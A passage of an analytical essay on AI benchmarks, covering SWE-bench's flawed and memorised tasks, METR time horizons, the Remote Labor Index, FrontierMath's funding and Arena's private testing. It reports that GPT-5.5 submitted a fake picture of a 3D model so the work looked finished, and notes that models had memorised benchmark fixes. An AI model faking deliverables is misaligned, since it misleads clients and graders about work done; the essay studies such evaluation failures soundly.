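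Koyejo uses this to explain why critics and defenders of benchmarks talk past each other. A researcher deciding which of two designs to develop needs a compass, meaning a benchmark that only has to rank the designs correctly. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe to use needs a certificate, meaning a benchmark where the level of the score is meaningful. A mistake with the compass usually wastes some of the team's training, while a mistake with the certificate usually harms someone who had no part in the measurement. Koyejo adds that even the ranking becomes unreliable if some developers train for a test much more than others.

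This is a strong reply to the complaint that benchmarks measure badly, but a weaker one to the complaint that they redirect research. The new photographs in Recht's test set posed the same problem as the old ones, so the stable ranking shows that researchers had found better image classifiers, but not that image classification deserved so much of their time.

The defenders' argument more relevant to redirection is that in both 1987 and 2012 a benchmark helped a method that many experts looked down on. Reviewers who regarded hidden Markov models as dumb engineering might have gone on rejecting them for years, but they couldn't easily dispute a count of correct words. Benchmarks can therefore open a field to outsiders as well as narrow it. One effect may follow the other, since deep learning became the orthodoxy soon after its success as an outsider in 2012.

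The statistician David Donoho, whom Campolo quotes, goes further and holds that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields where researchers applied the Common Task Framework systematically. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that the framework caused the success.

### Would research have gone there anyway?

Companies pay programmers well, so there is demand for AI that can write code. Public websites hold enormous amounts of code, so training data are easy to get. And a computer can run a program to check whether it works. All three make programming attractive to teach a model and easy to write a benchmark for. Coding benchmarks would be popular and progress in coding would be fast even if no developer had ever looked at a score. Donoho's pattern could arise in the same way, because problems that suit a common task often suit machine learning too.

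The influence can also run from research to benchmarks. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of language researchers, older academics remember a small community where everybody knew each other and judged systems by watching demonstrations. They date the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field was growing fast. Some think benchmarks arrived with people from statistics and machine learning, while others think the field had become too big to coordinate through personal contacts. In either case, part of the change in research came before the benchmarks.

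Speech recognition suggests that demand can keep a field going without much help from a public test. According to *Datasets*, no major open benchmark now provides enough data to train a system that could compete with the big companies' own, yet Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all use speech recognition in their products. Protein folding suggests that a public test can still draw researchers to a problem. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, whom Koch and Peterson quote, thinks the problem suited DeepMind because it already had "clear objectives and metrics", which is rare in science. If he is right, the CASP contest helped to attract the company. But he was judging from outside the company, and a solution to protein folding was also valuable in itself.

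These histories and counts can't settle the matter, because none of them compares similar research with and without a benchmark. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year on recognising birds by their songs and 100 on recognising insects. Two years after somebody launches a benchmark for birds, they publish 180 on birds and 150 on insects. If both topics would otherwise have grown equally, the benchmark added about 30 papers a year, not the 80 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest. That assumption may be wrong, because people tend to launch benchmarks for topics they already expect to grow.

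The best evidence therefore comes from events that happened for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. Netflix announced a second contest in August 2009 but cancelled it over privacy, after two researchers had identified some of its customers in the supposedly anonymous ratings. If contests steer research, work on the problem Netflix had chosen should have grown less than work on similar problems that got a contest. Privacy lawsuits might also have scared researchers away, so it would help to look separately at work that needed no personal data.

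A withdrawn benchmark could provide a similar test. MS-Celeb-1M was one of the most used datasets in face recognition until it was withdrawn in a dispute over privacy. Companies and governments still wanted face recognition after the withdrawal. If the dataset had been steering research, methods that did particularly well on it should then have lost ground to other methods. The retirement of a coding benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified could also provide such a test, provided researchers can separate the effects of losing the benchmark from the effects of whatever made people give it up.

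Corrections to benchmarks may offer the best chance to isolate the effect of rankings on research. When the organisers of a benchmark find wrong answers in it and recalculate the scores, two models can swap places while demand, data and the ease of checking answers stay the same. If researchers then start building on the new leader, the ranking is the most likely reason. They might instead be responding sensibly to evidence that one method is better, so the most informative swaps would be those where the gap was a tenth of a point both before and after the correction, too small to matter except for rank.

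## Do models gain the ability a benchmark names, or only a higher score?

When a benchmark draws developers to a problem, their models may get better at the problem or only at the benchmark. Evidence from outside the test can help tell which has happened. Suppose last year's best model scored 60% on a coding benchmark and could finish 30% of a sample of real programming jobs. This year's models might turn out in three ways.

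| Outcome | This year's models | In MacKenzie's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The named ability grows | The best scores 80% and finishes 45% of the jobs | Barnesian, if work towards the test helped cause the growth |
| Only the score grows | The best scores 80% and still finishes 30% | Mildly counterperformative, because a given score now means less |
| The score stops tracking the ability | One scores 80% and finishes 25%, while another scores 70% and finishes 45% | Counterperformative |

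A higher score usually reflects only some gain in the ability the benchmark names. A 20-point rise can come partly from skill and partly from test answers that leaked into the training data. A score can also track ability up to some level and then stop tracking it.

### How SWE-bench turns a bug into a test

SWE-bench, first released in 2023, became the best-known coding benchmark. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*), and 850 of them come from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

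Each task starts with a problem that people have already reported and fixed. In one, Django's login code searched the database even when nobody had supplied a username. A contributor added two lines that make the code stop early. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The second should pass both before and after the change, to check that it broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

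Contributors to the original projects wrote SWE-bench's tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works equally well can fail them. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset meant to exclude such tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers soon quoted the Verified score in most major model launches.

OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. The company picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks,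 the tests required a detail that the description left out. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, only slightly above the record at the time. Above that score, a model gains points mainly by guessing or remembering requirements that aren't in the description.

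Models had memorized parts of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. One task required an option called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this option around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions, and in one case Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that models from three companies had trained on material from the benchmark, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

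OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and retracted the recommendation five months later, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests are weak enough to let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of them and found unfair or misleading requirements in a further 24.7%. If the tasks with unfair or misleading requirements were impossible, no model could score much above 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have met some requirements that were missing or wrong in the task descriptions, either by inferring them from nearby code or by reproducing a memorized fix.

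A score can also rise because of the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and time limits. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares several companies' launch announcements. On the AutomationBench test, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. A gap that large probably comes from the set-up or the version of the test. Whether the difference matters to users depends on whether they get the same harness.

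### Coding ability outside the benchmark

Flawed tests can hide progress as well as exaggerate it, so the audits alone don't show whether models became better programmers. Another check is whether project maintainers would accept the code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 80% might complete only 40% of tasks acceptably. Maintainers also reject some human programmers' work, so the gap between models and people is smaller than it looks.

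METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has a different measure of coding ability. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to models, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon, a measure introduced in METR's original paper (2025), is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The usual calculation assumes that success becomes steadily less likely as tasks get longer:

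chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and k is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

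The exact number of hours is uncertain. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could more than double the horizons or more than halve them, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't add the same amount of difficulty each time. Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

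To judge whether ability grew, the trend in METR's results matters more than their level, and the trend is strong. Memorised SWE-bench fixes can't explain it, because METR uses other tasks. But METR's main tasks, like SWE-bench's, are ones where success is easy to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

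Companies' records of their own work suggest a smaller gain too. OpenAI's staff give its agents research tasks, and the agents finish 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That implies a horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

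Naam blames the messiness of real work, which is plausible. However, his benchmark figures are extrapolated from a separate index of benchmark scores rather than measured directly by METR. Staff may also give agents unclear or unusually hard tasks, some of which a person might fail too. Even so, the gap at the 50% level is tenfold, so anyone who reads METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work will probably be disappointed.

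### Paid work and the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures ordinary paid work more directly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 for the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the hiring site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026), an agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished product. People then compare the product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours.

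In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about 6. The record then rose to 4.2%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Leaked answers to coding tests can't explain why a model gets better at animation or architecture.

Part of the rise by July came from a better harness. A second agent, playing a demanding client, opened the files and sent work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had $150 to spend per project, while the other models had $50. Those changes make it harder to tell how much the model itself improved, but a customer could use the same setup, so the gain in finished work is real.

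The index is expensive to run because it depends on human graders. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders, the success rate they gave GPT-5.5 was nearly three times the rate human graders gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of its 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the model file. A developer that trained on scores from such graders would teach its models to produce work that looks finished, whether or not it is. Developers now advertise their results on the index, so future scores may be less independent of training than early ones.

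Epoch AI ran a smaller experiment using its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. Hong then tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard for an employee.

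Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks, and Fable 5.2 also did best of the models Anthropic compared on freelance projects, scoring about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. These are too few models to be conclusive, but they are some evidence that scores in general still track ability. In Koyejo's terms, a broad set of benchmarks still seems to work as a compass for choosing between models long after it has failed as a certificate that a model can do a job. A single benchmark near its ceiling may not even work as a compass, because if a tenth of its tasks depend on hidden requirements, a two-point lead could come entirely from those tasks.

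### Practice without leaked answers

A model can also gain points by practising the type of question in a test without seeing the test's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared language models released before and after November 2023 on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on the relevant type of question, the newer models' advantage disappeared.

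Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but only one has practised multiple-choice questions. That model scores 60% and the other 45%. After both have had the same practice, both score 62%. The original gap came from the difference in practice, which a search of the training data for leaked questions would not have detected. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore suggest giving all models the same practice before comparing them. Evaluators can do this only with models they can train, which usually excludes the strongest commercial ones.

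How much this practice matters depends on which skill the test measures. Being good at choosing between options A, B, C and D raises a model's MMLU score but has little use outside exams. Programmers do want models that can repair reported bugs, so training on SWE-bench's type of task may help models learn to program even if it makes the ranking unfair.

### Mathematics

Mathematics was the subject that developers' advertised tests covered most in 2025. In 2026, models solved many mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. They had no answers to memorise, which suggests that training for the tests had raised more than the scores. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the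 Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem.

OpenAI's results on open math problems show how broad the ability is. In October the company released results on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements, which takes more than searching for an exception.

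Models' mathematical ability grew far beyond what the popular tests could measure. AIME is a school competition in which every answer is a whole number, so a model can get full marks without writing a valid proof. A developer that cared only about its AIME score would have had no reason to keep improving its models' mathematics once they answered every question. The further gains suggest that developers wanted more than a high AIME score.

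A rival explanation is that mathematics, like programming, is easy to check. During reinforcement learning, a computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one or run a proof checker millions of times at little expense. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted and where correctness is easy to verify. Both explanations therefore predict fast progress in these two subjects.

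The effects of easy checking and developers' attention are clearer in subjects that have only one of them. Epoch AI's data on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code without external tools, may show what happens when developers neglect a task that is easy to check. Recent training hasn't focused on that set-up, and progress on it hasn't accelerated as it has elsewhere. So easy checking may not be enough without developers' attention, although Epoch warns that it has too little early data to be confident. Developers do pursue freelance projects, which only people can grade reliably, and the best result rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. That makes it doubtful that progress requires automatic checking of the final product, though skills learned on checkable tasks may have helped.

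Neither example separates a benchmark's influence from a developer's other reasons for choosing a subject. Companies may have targeted mathematics because they wanted AI to do research, and used benchmarks only to follow progress. The ease of checking mathematical work seems to explain how far models have advanced better than benchmarks do, since it applies to research problems as well as competition questions. Benchmarks more plausibly affected which problems developers worked on first, by giving them a reason to start with competition questions that have short answers.

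### Abilities that nobody has defined

People largely agree on what success in coding and mathematics looks like outside the test, but many benchmarks name something vaguer, such as reasoning or harmlessness. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that about 78% came with a definition of the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only about 53% of the benchmarks came with evidence that the test measured the ability.

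Even when a benchmark defines an ability well, a higher score may be due to chance. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistical methods to compare models. On a test of 500 questions, the random choice of questions can shift a score of 80% by about 3.5 points either way, so a model that scores 81% may be no better than one that scores 79%.

A missing definition is harder to fix than missing statistics because, without a definition of the ability, nobody can say which tasks outside the test should have improved. Suppose a model's "reasoning" score rises from 60% to 80%, and its legal arguments get better, but it plans journeys as badly as before. People will disagree about whether its reasoning improved or only its score, depending on whether they take reasoning to mean argument or planning.

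## Who decides what benchmarks test?

The people who write a benchmark decide how to define the ability it names. Others influence the benchmark by funding it, running models on it, or choosing which of their own models' scores to advertise, and sometimes one company fills all four roles.

| Power | Who holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | Universities, developers, non-profits, data companies | The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI produced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions |
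| Paying for it | Developers, data companies, donors, governments | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems |
| Running it | Developers, non-profits, rating firms, government institutes | The rating firm Artificial Analysis tests new models and combines the scores into an index |
| Advertising the results | Mainly developers | Google chose which scores to print when it launched Gemini |

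### What developers advertise

Baack and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on who writes benchmarks and which ones developers advertise. They collected announcements made in 2025 by 11 developers, seven Western and four Chinese. The table shows where the benchmarks' authors worked.

| Benchmarks | Industry | Academia | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.9% | 39.0% | 10.1% |
| Published in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% | 6.8% |
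| Published in 2025, used by Western developers | 64.5% | 27.9% | 7.4% |
| Published in 2025, used by Chinese developers | 46.2% | 45.4% | 8.3% |

Governments employed only 0.4% of the authors. "Industry" covers data companies and other firms as well as AI developers. The figures count authors, so a benchmark with hundreds of contributors weighs more than one with five. They also don't prove that industry's share is growing. The collection includes an older benchmark only if a developer still used it in 2025, and developers may take longer to adopt university benchmarks.

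In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had wholly or partly written. Just over half of these cases date from 2025. OpenAI alone advertised ten of its own benchmarks. A developer's benchmark can still be useful to others. For example, OpenAI's rivals widely adopted its SWE-bench Verified.

Choosing among existing tests may matter more than writing new ones. The two most popular benchmarks of 2025 were AIME 2025, a school competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions written for experiments on how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. AI developers turned both into standard measures of progress.

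Baack and colleagues count ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics. Their count is generous, since it includes GPQA Diamond, whose questions are all in chemistry, physics and biology. Still, four of the 15 are purely mathematical, and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, even though most people use AI products for other things.

Developers also decide what a test is supposed to show. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or skills for AI agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

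Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that. The exam could still rank models that were far apart, because chemistry, biology and medicine together make up 18% of it, and errors at that rate would affect about 5% of all its questions. But the review didn't show how many errors the other subjects contained.

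None of the 231 benchmarks in the collection tested safety, such as how well a model resists prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the model. Developers usually report such results in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, but Baack and colleagues left those out. Their finding therefore reflects what companies advertise and is only weak evidence of what they test.

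The study has other limits. It covers a single year, so it can't establish long-term trends. One person sorted the benchmarks into categories, though colleagues reviewed the results. The study also can't show which tests engineers use while building a model, and a company might advertise its AIME score but train towards something else.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, had privileged access to it and then advertised its own score. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. It consists of hundreds of original problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

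Few people outside the two organisations had known about that support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. More than 60 had contributed, and they had been told to keep their problems secret and not even discuss them by email.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems and solutions with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

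Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the forum post, saying that the secrecy had been a mistake and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several readers answered that OpenAI would still have much of the advantage, because it could run each experimental version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score, while its rivals couldn't. OpenAI denied that it had used the problems to guide o3's development.

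The withheld solutions make it possible to check for memorisation, at least in later models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports these results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

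The two gaps point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 Pro also did well on withheld problems, which made up five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved. These results are good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but they can't rule out a small advantage, because with only 53 withheld problems in the lower tiers, a gap there would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance.

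Testing on the withheld problems can't settle the complaint about experimental versions either. If OpenAI had used FrontierMath to choose between versions and ended up with a model that was better at mathematics, that model would also do better on the withheld problems. Its scores would accurately reflect its ability, but the benchmark would still have influenced OpenAI's work more than any other developer's.

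Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's sole access "has diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks and offer all AI companies access on equal terms. A later set consists of unsolved problems, so no funder can have the answers in advance. Anyone can pay for the programs that check solutions to these problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page. In September 2026 Epoch AI added 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits the mathematician Thomas Bloom with selecting them.

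The original benchmark also contained many mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%), according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Secrecy kept the problems out of training data, but it probably also delayed the discovery of errors, since so few people could check for them.

Epoch AI wanted a hard mathematics benchmark and approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to fund FrontierMath. The funding made a benchmark of that size possible and gave OpenAI access that no rival had, but there is no sign that OpenAI chose what the benchmark tested.

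### Private testing on Arena

Arena is a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The users therefore write the test, one question at a time, but Arena decides which models they see and which scores to publish. It calculates the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches:

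chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Here a and b are the two models' scores. With a lead of 100 points, a model should win about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site but published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. No university laboratory tested any.

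Testing many versions can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose a company enters three identical models whose true score is 1200, and chance gives them 1185, 1200 and 1215. If the company keeps only the best result, its score is 15 points too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

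Arena replied that such gaps are within the normal margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for the identical copies. It also pointed out that new votes keep arriving after a release, so a lucky score drifts back toward the model's true level. Arena calculated that a developer that tests 50 versions gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an equally good model. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, but the simulations depended on an assumption about how much the versions differ. Their paper also gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

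Arena seems to be right that luck adds little. But a developer that tests versions with real differences can keep the one voters like best, and that gain doesn't fade. Arena considers this a benefit, because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". Choosing a version this way also lets the benchmark change what the developer releases. Whether that change is good depends on whether voters prefer the more useful answer or just the more charming one.

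The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's reply skipped the most interesting point, that companies could enter dozens of models and never reveal how the weaker ones scored. Outsiders could have used those scores to judge how reliably a company makes good models.

Arena's leaderboard influenced what Meta built for Llama 4. In April 2025 Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, and users were puzzled because it didn't seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it gave the public. Arena tightened its rules and said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made this clearer. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different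 models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap*.

Developers also get data from Arena, because they can see what users ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all requests and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Arena objected that the paper put open models at under 9%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings it to 38.6%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

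Singh and colleagues tested how much such data help by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena objected that the related test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the test's rankings closely match Arena's own, so the data would probably help on Arena too.

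Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that users saw their model less often than rival models. Arena was defending its reputation. It says that any developer may test unreleased models, and that it helped Cohere test nine in early 2025, more than it did for OpenAI or xAI. But this policy most helps companies that have many versions to test.

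### Do companies gain by shaping the tests?

*The Benchmark Ceiling*, by Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, offers a simple model of why a company might try to influence a benchmark's design. Each question has a weight in the final score, and lobbying can change it:

new weight = old weight + λ × effort × advantage

A company's effort is what it spends on influence, its advantage is 1 if the question suits its models and 0 if it doesn't, and λ measures how easily the company can influence the designers. Companies have more reason to lobby when a high score is worth more to them and when the designers are easier to influence (a larger λ).

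Suppose one developer's model scores 9 in mathematics and 5 in drafting contracts, and a rival's model scores 5 and 9. If a benchmark weights the two subjects equally, both models get 7. If the first developer persuades the benchmark's designers to give mathematics a weight of 0.6 and contracts 0.4, its model gets 7.4 and the rival's gets 6.6, though neither model has changed. The rival now has a reason to move staff from contracts to mathematics.

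Esposito and Zhang expect companies to influence which questions a benchmark includes more often than how it weights them. They predict too few independent benchmarks, because nobody can charge for most of the benefit they provide, and too many benchmarks that make their creators look good.

The model gives a reason for companies to want influence, but it doesn't show that they have used it. FrontierMath fits the model only partly, since Epoch AI chose the subject. On Arena, developers affected which models voters saw but had no control over what voters asked. The model also leaves out that developers can ignore any test on which they do badly, which is easier than lobbying. Lobbying therefore makes sense mainly for tests that a company can't ignore.

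Money may matter more as tests get harder, because fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang use pay data for more than 1,000 professionals at micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. Structured tasks paid more than these people's main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data cover training work as well as test writing, and micro1 benefits commercially if people believe expert judgment is scarce. But FrontierMath provides similar evidence. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is a small sum for OpenAI but a large one for most university departments.

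### Harm that nobody intends

Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarks can do harm even when nobody tries to manipulate them. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that injustice can result from many people following ordinary rules for acceptable reasons. A doctoral student works on a popular benchmark because she needs to publish, a reviewer asks for the usual comparison, and a company buys training data that raises its score. Together they make it harder for anyone to succeed by working on something the benchmark doesn't test.

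Young described several forms of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking:

- **Exploitation:** many researchers contribute improvements, but the companies that can afford to build large products collect most of the gains.
- **Marginalisation:** groups without enough computing power can't compete, and work on less common languages gets little attention.
- **Powerlessness:** researchers and users have to accept scores whose terms they had no part in setting.
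- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everyone.

Branford and Kraft call this injustice "avoidable", a term from the political theorist Maeve McKeown. Nobody set out to create it, but the large companies could change it and haven't.

Language is their most convincing example. Training data cost money, and if the popular tests are in English, paying for Yoruba data does little to raise a developer's scores. Developers do advertise one multilingual test, MMMLU, which appeared in 24.5% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied. But MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, so it measures how well a model answers translated questions from an English exam. This fits Branford and Kraft's complaint that multilingual tests usually start from English ones.

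Companies would probably neglect speakers of less common languages even without leaderboards, because these speakers are a smaller market and there is less text to train on. Benchmarks may therefore not be the main reason for the neglect, but Branford and Kraft don't separate their effect from these other causes. They also overstate the FrontierMath case when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The secrecy was wrong, but Epoch AI could still use the withheld problems to check later scores.

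### Does anyone control the direction?

Both arguments assume that influence over benchmarks brings influence over AI development, but Baack and colleagues found that benchmark use is fragmented. In their collection, 63.2% of benchmarks were each used by only one developer, and whoever controls such a test has little influence over the rest of the field. No benchmark maker has a position comparable to that of the big index providers.

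AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and 74.5% included at least one of five general-knowledge tests: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MMMU, Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU. Developers therefore share a short list of tests, and each adds many of its own. The short list also varies by region. MMMU, which combines questions with images, ranks second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones.

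The shared tests steer developers in the same direction, towards exam questions in mathematics and science, but no one seems to have planned this. The people who write AIME intended it for teenagers. Developers probably adopted AIME because the questions were hard, new ones came out every year, and a computer could mark the answers. Branford and Kraft's account of many separate decisions adding up fits this better than an account of one company taking control of the tests.

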